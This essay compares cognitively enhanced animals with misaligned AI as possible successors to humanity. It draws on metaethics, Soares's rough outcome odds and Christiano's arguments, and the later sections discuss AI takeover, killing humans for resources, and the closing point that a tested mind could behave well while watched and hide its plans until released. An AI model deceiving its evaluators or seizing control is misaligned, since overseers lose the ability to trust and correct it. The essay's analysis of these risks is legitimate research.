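Even if the lion came to believe in universal benevolence, he might go on killing cubs. Singer and de Lazari-Radek distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not anyone wants to do it, from motivating reasons, which require a desire. Sekatskaya (2026) makes a related point about realism in *Against Coercion*, that nobody can break a physical law but an agent can recognise a moral law as binding and still break it.

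A realist who predicts that enhanced animals would come to share values, and not just beliefs about values, must also assume that seeing the truth would motivate them. Some philosophers think that nobody sincerely judges that they ought to do something without feeling at least some motivation to do it. This does not help the realist much, because on this view a lion that feels no motivation has not made the judgement, but he may understand every argument for it as well as a human does.

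The animal might instead want to do whatever it has most reason to do. Many people seem to want this, perhaps because they grew up having to justify themselves to others. An enhanced animal from a talkative flock might come to want it too. But if intelligence and goals are independent, greater intelligence alone would not give the animal that desire.

### Street's dilemma

Street doubts that any such truths exist. She starts from the fact that people almost everywhere value their own survival, think they owe more to their children than to strangers, and believe in returning favours. They could have believed the opposite, but creatures that did would have left few descendants. Natural selection shaped these judgements indirectly, through simpler tendencies that humans share with other animals and later put into words. A chimpanzee, for instance, seems to feel that a companion's help calls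 for help in return. If our ancestors had lived like lions or bees, our considered moral views would probably have been different too.

Realists must therefore explain how natural selection relates to moral truth. They can deny that the two are connected or claim that selection led us towards the truth, but Street argues that both answers fail.

If there is no connection between the origin of human values and what is actually right, human values could be right only by an unlikely chance. Reflection would not fix this, because people can test a value only against their other values, which have the same origin. Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. The lion would be sure that he ought to kill the cubs and humans would be sure that he ought not to, but neither would have good grounds for confidence.

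The best realist reply is that reason gives us at least one way of judging values that selection has not distorted. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that selection explains many of our values, including our preference for our own relatives, and conclude that we should not trust those values. They exempt universal benevolence because selection would not have favoured it. Aubé Beaudoin (2015), in *La réponse naturelle*, considers this an inadequate answer to the dilemma. Hauskeller argues that if reason evolved as a package, belief in universal benevolence may be a by-product of our reasoning, and we can explain the belief without supposing that it is true. The same might be said of advanced mathematics, but mathematicians can check one another's proofs, and moral philosophers have no test as decisive.

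Kahane argues in *Evolution and Impartiality* that this reply undermines itself. To do what is best for everyone, an animal has to know what is good or bad for them. Selection easily explains why animals think pain is bad, so if an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. The lion would then know that he ought to benefit everyone, but wouldn't know what would benefit them.

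Realists can answer that we know pain is bad because we feel it, not because evolution gave us a theory about it. Street had already considered pain, imagining a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation from the break. The sensation no longer seems to give him a reason to stop it, though he has other reasons to let the leg heal. If "pain" instead means a sensation that a creature is inclined to avoid, its badness depends partly on that inclination, which is one of the creature's own attitudes.

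A realist could accept this and still hold that pain is bad for any creature that dislikes it, whatever anyone believes. The lion would then have something in common with humans, as would the bee if bees can suffer. But a lion who is certain that his own pain is bad still needs a reason to care about a cub's pain.

### Did evolution favour moral knowledge?

Realists who claim a connection between natural selection and moral truth can say that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that just as selection gave cheetahs speed, it may have given humans the ability to respond to reasons. Street calls this the tracking account. She prefers a simpler explanation, that values link situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they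 did care for them, whether or not the thought was true.

Her explanation needs no moral truths. It also makes the benefit clearer, because failing to notice a moral truth can't physically harm an animal the way failing to notice a fire can. And it explains values that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist can hardly say that people evolved this tendency because outsiders really do matter less.

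Some realists defend the tracking account anyway. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. David Enoch has proposed that values can be connected to moral truth without tracking it. If survival is at least somewhat good, and selection makes animals value things that help them survive, their values will often be correct even though selection never responded to moral truth. This would mean that the lion is right to protect his own cubs and wrong to kill another male's. But Enoch has to assume that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs that Street's argument calls into question.

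Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain moral claim is true, and the other side if it is false. He concludes that, either way, evolution adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced.

Another common reply is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the worry that evolution also shaped our judgements about what we have reason to believe, so the argument would make these reasons depend on our attitudes too, which seems absurd. Street thinks her argument does extend to reasons for belief, though she does not pursue the point. Moral realists have a particular problem here, because an animal with badly mistaken beliefs about numbers or predators would tend to die, while one with mistaken moral beliefs could do very well.

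The dilemma weakens the idea that inherited feelings reveal moral truth much more than the idea that abstract reasoning does. A realist who expects the lion to become kind therefore has to rely almost entirely on the lion's reasoning and its desire to follow that reasoning.

### Starting from what the animal cares about

Street's own view is a form of constructivism. On this view, a creature has a reason to do something if it would still think so once it had tested all its values against one another and against the facts, and so reached what is called reflective equilibrium. Creatures can therefore be mistaken, as a man is if he thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment but would give up that belief on reflection. But Street holds that no standard exists apart from what creatures value, and writes that nothing was valuable before life began.

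On this view, whether the lion should spare the cubs depends on the rest of his values. If he also hates to see any young animal frightened, reflection might lead him to stop. If killing them conflicts with nothing else he cares about, he is making no mistake, however horrible humans find it. Constructivists should expect an enhanced ape to end up closer to human values than an enhanced bee would, because the ape starts closer to them, but they should not expect even two enhanced apes to agree completely.

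An enhanced animal could also read Street. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider how such reading might affect an artificial mind, and much of their analysis applies to any mind that can revise its values. They describe somebody who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that a pill caused the belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but it is no longer justified. An evolutionary debunking argument applies the same reasoning to beliefs about value that natural selection caused.

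How much such an argument would change an animal depends on which values it targets. A local argument undermines particular values, such as a desire for revenge or a preference for one's own species, and leaves others that can be used to correct them, while a global argument undermines all values and may leave none for that purpose. Even a successful argument makes a value less certain but doesn't prove it wrong. Dale and Saad also warn that a mind which learned to reject group loyalty might go on to reject the importance of friends and family. An enhanced raven that came to care about strangers could, by the same reasoning, later stop caring about anyone.

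A clever mind would have to care a lot about objective truth to discover the same values. A raven that feeds its mate only because it believes this is objectively right might stop when the belief no longer seems justified, but a raven that feeds its mate out of love would not have to stop.

Constructivism does not remove these problems completely. Dale and Saad point out that it is itself a claim about morality that is supposed to be true whatever anyone thinks, so debunking arguments may apply to it. A fully informed mind would also know how its values evolved, and some of them might not survive that knowledge. A lion that learned he wanted to kill cubs because the urge had helped spread his ancestors' genes might reject it, or he might not mind.

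### Does acting for reasons commit an animal to respecting others?

Korsgaard gives the lion's starting values less weight. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that a creature able to step back from its impulses needs a reason to act. It finds reasons in its practical identities, the descriptions under which it values itself, such as mother, friend or guard of this hive. It could give up any one of these identities, but without any it would have no reasons to act. It needs them because it is a reflective agent. Korsgaard concludes that if such a creature, of any species, values anything at all, it must value its own reflective agency, which she calls its humanity.

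The last step concerns other agents. Korsgaard holds that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. If the lion's agency gives him a reason to resist being caged, it also gives others a reason not to cage him, and their agency likewise gives him reasons. In *Fellow Creatures* she extends this to animals that cannot reflect. She argues that a rational animal that values itself also values its own comfort and survival as an animal, and so should care about the comfort and survival of other animals. A lion that accepted this argument would have obligations even to the cubs.

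In later work Street objected that a perfectly coherent agent could lack any such commitment. Her example, borrowed from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. He knows all the facts and pursues his aim consistently. Most people would call him evil, but it is hard to find a contradiction in his values. Street concluded that no particular values follow from the mere fact that a creature values something.

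Street's social insects would consider their own survival good only insofar as it was useful to the community. An enhanced bee could likewise value her ability to reflect only insofar as it was useful to the hive. She would need this ability to value the hive, but she would not have to value the ability for its own sake, just as people need oxygen to value anything but do not value oxygen for its own sake.

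The step from valuing one's own freedom to valuing other agents' freedom is also doubtful. The lion can accept that his freedom gives him a reason to protect it, and that a zebra's freedom gives the zebra a reason to run. He treats both cases alike, much as football fans understand that the other side wants to win. Korsgaard would answer that he has misunderstood what reasons are, but he could reply that he understands her idea of a reason and prefers his own.

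### Norms among equals

The lion may still have practical reasons to follow some norms. Sekatskaya suggests that any sufficiently intelligent social beings would adopt certain norms because they need them to cooperate and survive. A group whose members freely killed one another, for example, would probably die out. Her argument doesn't depend on objective moral truths or a special theory of agency. But she adds that cooperation must remain mutually beneficial, and between the strong and the weak it often isn't.

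Suppose that a flock of enhanced ravens gains 10 units from peaceful trade with a neighbouring flock and would gain 50 from taking the neighbours' valley. If the flocks are equally powerful, the winner of a war loses 60 units in the fighting, so even victory leaves it 10 units worse off, and peace is the better choice. If one flock becomes so powerful that it would lose only 1 unit in the fighting, conquest brings it a net 49 units, while peace still brings 10. The norm against conquest is then no longer stable, although neither flock has changed its values.

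Weakness can be dangerous within a group too. Honeybees cooperate superbly, but once the mating season is over, the workers have no use for the males, which have no sting, and throw them out to die. Chimpanzees cooperate closely to kill outnumbered neighbours.

In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but far too weak to resist them or make them regret an injury. He thought humans ought to treat such creatures gently out of humanity, but that rules of justice would not bind humans in dealing with them, because those rules exist for the benefit of those who need one another. This, he thought, was plainly the position of humans towards animals. By the same reasoning, rules of justice would not bind an animal so enhanced that humans could not resist it, and humans would have to hope it was humane.

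Fear may lead the strong to give the weak some protection. A flock that might one day lose its power has a reason to support rules that would then protect it, and a flock that crushes its neighbours may lose the trust of other strong flocks. A single animal far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to fear either outcome.

### What would "worthwhile" mean?

If realism is true, humans could fail to recognise worthwhile values and so be wrong about which animal lives are worthwhile. Suppose the enhanced bee decides that building perfect honeycomb matters more than friendship. Most people would think she had missed something, but if she reasons far better than they do, they should take her opinion as seriously as they would a better mathematician's.

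For a constructivist like Street, disagreeing with humans does not by itself make the bee wrong. On some accounts of moral language, "good" refers to one thing when humans use it and another when bees do, so the two would not be contradicting each other. When people ask whether the bee's life is worthwhile, they are asking whether it has what they would value on reflection. Their answer could still change, because people may come to value animal lives they now overlook if the arguments against favouring one's own species succeed.

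Kantians care more about how the bee pursues her aims than about what they are. Building honeycomb would be worthwhile because a reflective agent had chosen it, as long as she respected other agents while doing it. Her determination to kill her brothers would not be worthwhile, because killing them would violate that condition.

Judging enhanced animals by human values need not be prejudice in favour of humans, though it can sound like it. Some writers on the far future point out that concern for all minds is itself a human value, and perhaps not a common one elsewhere. Just as a person can oppose nationalism while belonging to a nation, a human can want a very strange mind to flourish, even one that would never return the concern. Judged by concern for all minds, a world run by enhanced bees could be full of honeycomb, music and devoted sisters and still fall badly short, because the bees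 cared only about each other.

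## Would an enhanced animal be less bad than an arbitrary optimizer?

Suppose humans were going to lose control of the future to either an enhanced animal or an arbitrary optimizer. The animal would be the better choice if it did less harm or left more of value behind, even if it were not admirable. For example, a world run by enhanced bees could fall badly short of a good outcome and still be much better than one that an optimizer had turned into paperclips.

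The fate of the people already alive is a separate question from what would fill the rest of the future. Enhanced ravens might wipe out humanity and then build a civilisation full of friendship and play, while an optimizer might conceivably leave the Earth alone and turn every other planet into paperclips. Writers on AI risk have discussed both questions by comparing badly designed AI with intelligent aliens, and much of what they say also applies to enhanced animals.

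### Similar origins, similar values?

Natural selection shaped the values of humans and ravens under some of the same conditions. Both species have helpless young, depend on particular companions and have time to practise skills before they need them. An enhanced raven would therefore probably start with some attachments and pleasures that humans recognise. A goal drawn at random from everything a mind could pursue would lack this history and would almost certainly have nothing to do with friendship, children or enjoyment.

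Common ancestry gives an enhanced animal a further advantage over an alien. An alien social species might have evolved something like affection because it faced similar problems, but the underlying mechanisms would be different. A chimpanzee's ancestors separated from ours only about six or seven million years ago, so its emotions probably work much like ours. The advantage is smaller for a raven and smallest for an octopus.

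In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow researcher on AI risk, argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. They show how far values can differ with a parable about the Correct-Nest aliens, intelligent birds that evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones, such as thirteen.

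*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book, continues the parable with a conversation between two of these birds. One expects other intelligent species to adopt correct nests eventually, because a species rich enough to travel between stars could put the right number of stones in its nests for a tiny share of its wealth. His companion answers that the cost is irrelevant because other species would not care about correct nests at all, and would choose different goals if they wanted new ones. But she thinks love and friendship are "less complicated and contingent", and could imagine them arising in "quite a few evolved species". She is less hopeful about any machine that such a species might build.

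Some human values may evolve readily in many species, while others may be quirks of our own evolution. Care of young and attachment to companions have appeared in many lineages, but impartial fairness and concern for strangers are so rare outside humans that they may be such quirks. Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that many details of human niceness are contingent, so even a kind enhanced animal might be kind in ways that humans found odd. A civilisation of enhanced ravens could have devoted couples and friends but no courts that treated strangers fairly.

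The book uses the parable to predict that most powerful AIs would not choose a future full of happy, free people, for the same reason that most aliens would not choose a prime number of stones and most lottery tickets do not win. *IABIED misc discussion thread*, a 2025 discussion among readers of the book, includes the objection that this proves too much. A small target is easier to miss than a large one, but someone who aims at it may still hit it. Another reader objects that the argument treats all possible minds as equally likely. Both objections are stronger for an enhanced animal than for an AI, because the animal's starting motives would not be random and biologists could study them in its unenhanced relatives first.

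The economist Robin Hanson objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that, by the book's reasoning, we should also condemn our own descendants, since selection and culture will change their values. He suspects that joy is common among minds and that a mind's history tells us something about what it will want later. An unsigned reply below his essay compares values to engines. Most ways of putting iron together do not produce a working engine, but a knowledgeable engineer can alter an engine without ruining it.

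An unenhanced raven already has a working mind, though it evolved for a different way of life from ours. Enhancers who understood the raven's brain well might make it far more intelligent while preserving its affections. If they changed the brain with little understanding of it, they could end up with something much closer to an arbitrary optimizer.

### Rough odds

In 2022 Soares put numbers on the comparison between aliens and AI. He imagined choosing an evolved alien species at random and giving it control of our part of the universe, to use as it would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. He also considered a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what humans would ideally want, taking control instead. He sorted the possible results from "strong utopia" downwards. A "meh" outcome is less than pretty good but no worse than an empty universe, and a "weak dystopia" is worse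 than an empty universe. The percentages below come from his odds:

| Outcome | Alien: odds | Alien: chance | Misaligned AI: chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 1 | 1.1% | About 0 |
| Weak utopia | 1 | 1.1% | About 0 |
| Pretty good | 40 | 43.5% | About 0 |
| "Meh", with conscious minds | 20 | 21.7% | 10% |
| "Meh", without conscious minds | 25 | 27.2% | 90% |
| Weak dystopia | 5 | 5.4% | About 0 |

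Soares estimates about a 46% chance that the future under the alien would be pretty good or better. He gives almost no chance under either ruler to a strong dystopia, in which something actively makes the world as bad as it can. He calls all these numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff, and publishes them because words like "likely" would be even vaguer.

Which ruler is better depends on how bad a dystopia would be as well as on the odds. If every good outcome is worth +1, every "meh" outcome 0 and a weak dystopia −*d*, the alien's expected value is (42 − 5*d*)/92 and the AI's is 0. The alien's is higher when *d* is below 8.4, so somebody who accepts Soares's odds should prefer the alien unless a dystopia is more than 8.4 times as bad as a good future is good.

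Many people would probably accept the alien on these terms if the dystopia were a harsh empire whose subjects had slightly more misery than happiness. But if the dystopia were full of torture, somebody who thinks preventing agony matters far more than creating happiness might set *d* at 100. The alien's expected value would then be about −5, so that person should choose the AI.

The result also depends heavily on unlikely outcomes. If a strong utopia were worth 100 ordinary good futures, the break-even point would rise from 8.4 to 28.2, even though Soares puts the chance of such a utopia at only 1 in 92. If dystopias were three times as likely as he thinks, with the other odds unchanged, the break-even point would fall to 2.8.

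Zero may be too high a value for the optimizer's outcome. Pain helps animals learn and avoid injury, so an optimizer might build workers that feel pain if that were the most efficient way to make them work well, and it would have no reason to spare them. If the tenth of AI futures with conscious minds were as bad as the alien's dystopias, futures that bad would be nearly twice as likely under the AI as under the alien, and the alien would be better however large *d* was.

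Even a complex arbitrary goal can have an empty result. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that destroys all life it can reach and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are very complex, because no two puppets say quite the same thing. But the puppets feel nothing, there is no audience, and the AI has taken itself apart to make room for more shows. An enhanced raven that loved hiding things might create something equally elaborate, but at least the raven would be there to enjoy it.

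An AI trained on human writing may not be an arbitrary optimizer, even if its makers fail to give it the goals they intended. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* calls the paperclip maximizer a stereotype and objects that people often just assume unaligned AIs would have alien or random preferences. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that present systems learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape what they want. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes in this way, because they had no concept of doing so. However, Carlsmith also thinks that AI motives may well be strange even if they seem familiar. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence could excel in an ethics exam and still want only to make tiny titanium cubes. Human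 writing also records people's worst motives. Dale and Saad note that some people are sociopaths and sadists, and a system that can imitate anybody could imitate them. An AI trained on human writing might still end up closer to human values than an enhanced raven would, but it might only be better at describing those values.

Soares's odds for aliens need adjusting before they apply to animals. He gives a large share of the probability to futures without conscious minds because he suspects that consciousness is an accident of human evolution. He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious, rather than few, at only 1:2 or 1:3. Most people are more confident that chimpanzees and ravens feel things. Soares warns against inferring too much from behaviour, since a dog can sneeze as we do without having thoughts like ours about sneezing. But chimpanzees' brains are so similar to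 ours that we can be much more confident that they have feelings than that aliens do.

Suppose that an enhanced animal would certainly fill its future with conscious minds, and that the remaining outcomes kept Soares's proportions. The chance of a good future would rise to about 63%, and the chance of a dystopia to about 7.5%. The break-even point would still be 8.4, because it depends only on the ratio between these two chances. Greater similarity to humans therefore helps the case for the animal only if it raises the chance of a good future by a larger factor than the chance of a dystopia.

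### The dangers of caring about the same things

A paperclip maximizer might kill a man for the iron in his blood, but it would not care whether he suffered. A mind that does care what others feel may want them to be happy, or may want its enemies to be miserable. Soares accepts that a random alien's world could turn out worse than a random AI's, because the alien is more likely to care about the things we care about and so to push them to extremes in either direction. He expects both the best and the worst outcomes to come from conscious aliens. He guesses that overlap with what we care about still helps on balance, but he is not confident.

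Cruelty towards harmless victims seems to be rare in animals, but revenge is more plausible, since chimpanzees have made an effort to watch somebody hit a food thief. An enhanced chimpanzee that remembered a laboratory cage might want to see humans in general suffer. If it also had the medicine to keep its victims alive, it could do more harm than any chimpanzee has ever done. A paperclip maker might hurt people to frighten them into obeying, but it would stop once this no longer helped it make paperclips, whereas a vengeful mind might continue after it had won.

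Domination is a less extreme danger and probably a more likely one. An animal that loves rank needs others to outrank, so an enhanced chimpanzee might keep conquered humans alive as its subordinates. They would have to give way to it, flatter it and perhaps fight its wars. But low-ranking chimpanzees still eat, play and raise young, and many people in history have lived under brutal rulers without thinking they would have been better off dead. If people kept their families and enough food, such a future could well be better than an empty world. It would be much worse if the ruler enjoyed humiliating them, or if its rivals competed to own the most humans.

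Indifference may be the most serious danger. Enhanced chimpanzees could be devoted to one another and still farm monkeys for meat on a thousand planets. If each citizen had a good life worth +1, and the farms kept five monkeys per citizen, each with a miserable life worth −0.3, the total would be −0.5 per citizen, so an empty universe would be better. A visitor who met only the citizens might miss this and think the civilisation very happy.

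Technology could end such farming without anybody becoming kinder. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that people keep cows partly because we can't yet turn the same material into anything more useful to us. If cultured meat became cheap enough, the number of cows might collapse, as the number of horses fell after people invented the car. An indifferent chimpanzee civilisation would give up its farms once it had a cheaper way to make meat. It would keep them only if it valued something about the farming itself, such as tradition, the thrill of a hunt or the taste of real monkey meat.

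An arbitrary optimizer would be just as indifferent to monkeys, and would probably destroy them all, along with their forests and any young alien civilisations it reached. For other species, the choice is therefore mostly between extinction and whatever use an enhanced animal would have for them. A wild monkey that the chimpanzees left alone would be much better off than under the optimizer, but a monkey on a bad enough farm would be worse off than if it had never lived.

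People therefore have different reasons to fear being ruled by a paperclip maker and by a chimpanzee. The paperclip maker would almost certainly leave nothing worth having, whereas the chimpanzee could leave a great deal. But the chimpanzee could also rule in ways that would give people reason to prefer the paperclip maker.

### Would it spare humanity?

In his essay, Soares explains why a powerful AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them. Living things contain energy it could use. If the AI captured most of the sun's light for its own use, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a second AI that could compete with it, and killing them would be simpler than watching them for ever.

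Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied below the essay that Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, which is very little if it will spend billions of years in space. Even a very slight preference for human survival would therefore outweigh the gain from killing everyone.

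Christiano thinks such slight preferences are probably common. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, honouring gods that hardly anyone believes in and treating fictional characters well. Minds tend to acquire their preferences messily, so a mind might easily come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than 99%.

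Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans. But he expected it to replace actual humans with a version it liked better, which he did not count as sparing them. He compared this with people who want to preserve nature. If they had the power, many of them would remove the parasites that eat animals alive, leaving a heavily edited version of nature.

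*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to the book, lists further ways in which slight kindness could go wrong. An AI that wanted people to get what they wanted might grant every wish, and so kill everyone the first time someone wished for it. Another might hold humanity for ever to the moral opinions of the 2020s. A third might count every creature as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mind has to care about people in just the right way, and that very few ways of caring are right.

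Humans have treated dogs much as Soares fears an AI would treat humans. People are fond of dogs, feed them and spend a lot on their medical care. They have also bred pugs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe, because they like how pugs look. An enhanced bonobo that was fond of humans might likewise breed them to be calmer, hairier and keener on being groomed. The humans might even enjoy it. Most people today would find this disturbing, but many would still prefer it to extinction.

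An enhanced animal would have more ways than an arbitrary optimizer to acquire the slight preference that Christiano describes. It or its grandparents might have grown up with people. It might find humans amusing or think of them as distant relatives. Soares suggests that human concern became as wide as it did because our ancestors depended on others outside their families, could not calculate exactly when kindness would benefit them, and gained power too quickly for natural selection to narrow their concern again. Enhanced animals could gain power even faster, within a generation. But that speed would only preserve whatever concern they already had, and ravens do not seem to have much for anyone beyond their mates and relatives.

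A whole species would also contain individuals with different tastes. If one enhanced raven in a thousand cared enough about humans to pay for a reserve, and the others did not mind, humans would survive. Wealthy people already buy land to protect animals that most of their neighbours never think about. An optimizer with a single goal has no minority that might do this.

However, if killing humans makes almost no difference to a powerful mind's resources, a slight wish to be rid of them would be as decisive as a slight liking for them. Christiano mentions that an AI might not like humans very much. An animal has more reason to dislike us than a paperclip maker does, since humans have taken its forests, eaten its relatives or kept it in zoos. A minority of ravens that hated humans could also do a lot of damage before the other ravens intervened, and the others might not intervene at all.

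War would be a further danger. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs, in which being a few days faster could decide who wins. Neither side could then take care with the Earth without risking defeat. Enhanced chimpanzees might face such conflicts quite often, since today's chimpanzees already fight neighbouring communities for territory, while a single optimizer with no rivals would face none.

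For people who mainly want themselves and their families to survive, slight kindness towards humans could make the enhanced animal a much better prospect than the optimizer. That kindness would do much less for the rest of the future. A reserve for humans on one planet would be a tiny part of a civilisation that spread through space, and the value of that civilisation would depend almost entirely on how its own members lived.

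### Choosing a successor by testing it

In an earlier discussion, Christiano asked when humans should hand over the future to minds that do not share their goals. He calls such a mind a good successor if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and the AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9. Judged only by the future it would create, a good successor must therefore be worth more than 0.9, nearly as much as an AI that does what people want. An enhanced animal that was only slightly better than a paperclip maker would fall far short of this standard.

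In Christiano's main example, programmers simulate a planet like the Earth and restart the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent species. When its civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. The simulated people might live a thousand times faster than we do, so they could soon overtake us. Christiano considers the plan wildly impractical, and uses it only to ask whether any mind could be a good successor to humans without being designed to share their goals.

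He begins with the golden rule. If we were the simulated species, we would want the others to give us a chance instead of risking everyone's extinction. If every civilisation in the universe followed this plan, each would in effect trade its own world for one inside another's simulation, and all would avoid the 10% risk of extinction. But an unkind civilisation could accept a new world and keep its old one, so kind civilisations would lose out to unkind ones.

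Christiano therefore adds a test. The programmers observe what the simulated species would do in their position, and hand over control only if it would do the same for another species. If one species in ten passes, they have to run the simulation about ten times. He thinks even selfish programmers might have a reason to take part, because they might be in a simulation themselves, with somebody testing their kindness.

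Christiano's critics argued that a species that would hand its world to anybody, kind or not, should fail the test, because choosing it would be little better than choosing its successor at random. The programmers would therefore have to predict whether the species would test its own successor properly, which in turn depends on whether that successor would do the same. The critics added that predicting how an alien society will behave might be as difficult as designing a safe AI. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could observe the species in a huge range of situations, and could even ask some of its members to explain the others. If simulated animals can feel, rerunning evolution would also be a moral problem, because it would repeat an immense amount of hunger, disease and infanticide.

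With enhanced animals, the first stage would be unnecessary, since evolution has already produced chimpanzees, ravens and magpies. Enhancers could modestly raise the intelligence of a small flock, see how it treated weaker birds that could do nothing for it, and move on to the next stage only if it treated those birds well. Christiano doubts that a civilisation's moral value depends on small details of its history, such as whether its planet was 10% smaller than ours. A raven's history differs from a human's far more than that, so the enhancers would have to judge the flock more by its behaviour than by its resemblance to humans.

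Even an imperfect test could greatly change the comparison with an arbitrary optimizer. Soares's odds give an alien species 42 chances of a good future for every 5 of a dystopia. Suppose a test rejected half of the species that would create good futures and four-fifths of those that would create dystopias. The odds among the species that passed would be 21:1, and the break-even point would rise from 8.4 to 21. Rejecting many good candidates would be acceptable if the enhancers could keep trying and no rejected flock escaped.

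Christiano also warns against confusing a mind's welfare with its fitness to rule. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment even if giving it control of the future would be a disaster, and a company could build an AI much better than any human at seeming lovable. This problem would be acute with enhanced animals. People who had watched a young chimpanzee learn to talk would find it hard to keep it in testing for years, and they might be right to feel guilty about it. But their affection for the chimpanzee would be little evidence of how it would treat them once it no longer needed them.

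The test would work best on animals too simple to realise they were being tested. A highly intelligent raven could work out what the enhancers hoped to see, and the ravens that most wanted power would have the strongest reason to behave that way. Ravens already hide food from one another and are careful about who is watching. An enhanced raven could similarly hide its plans until it was released.
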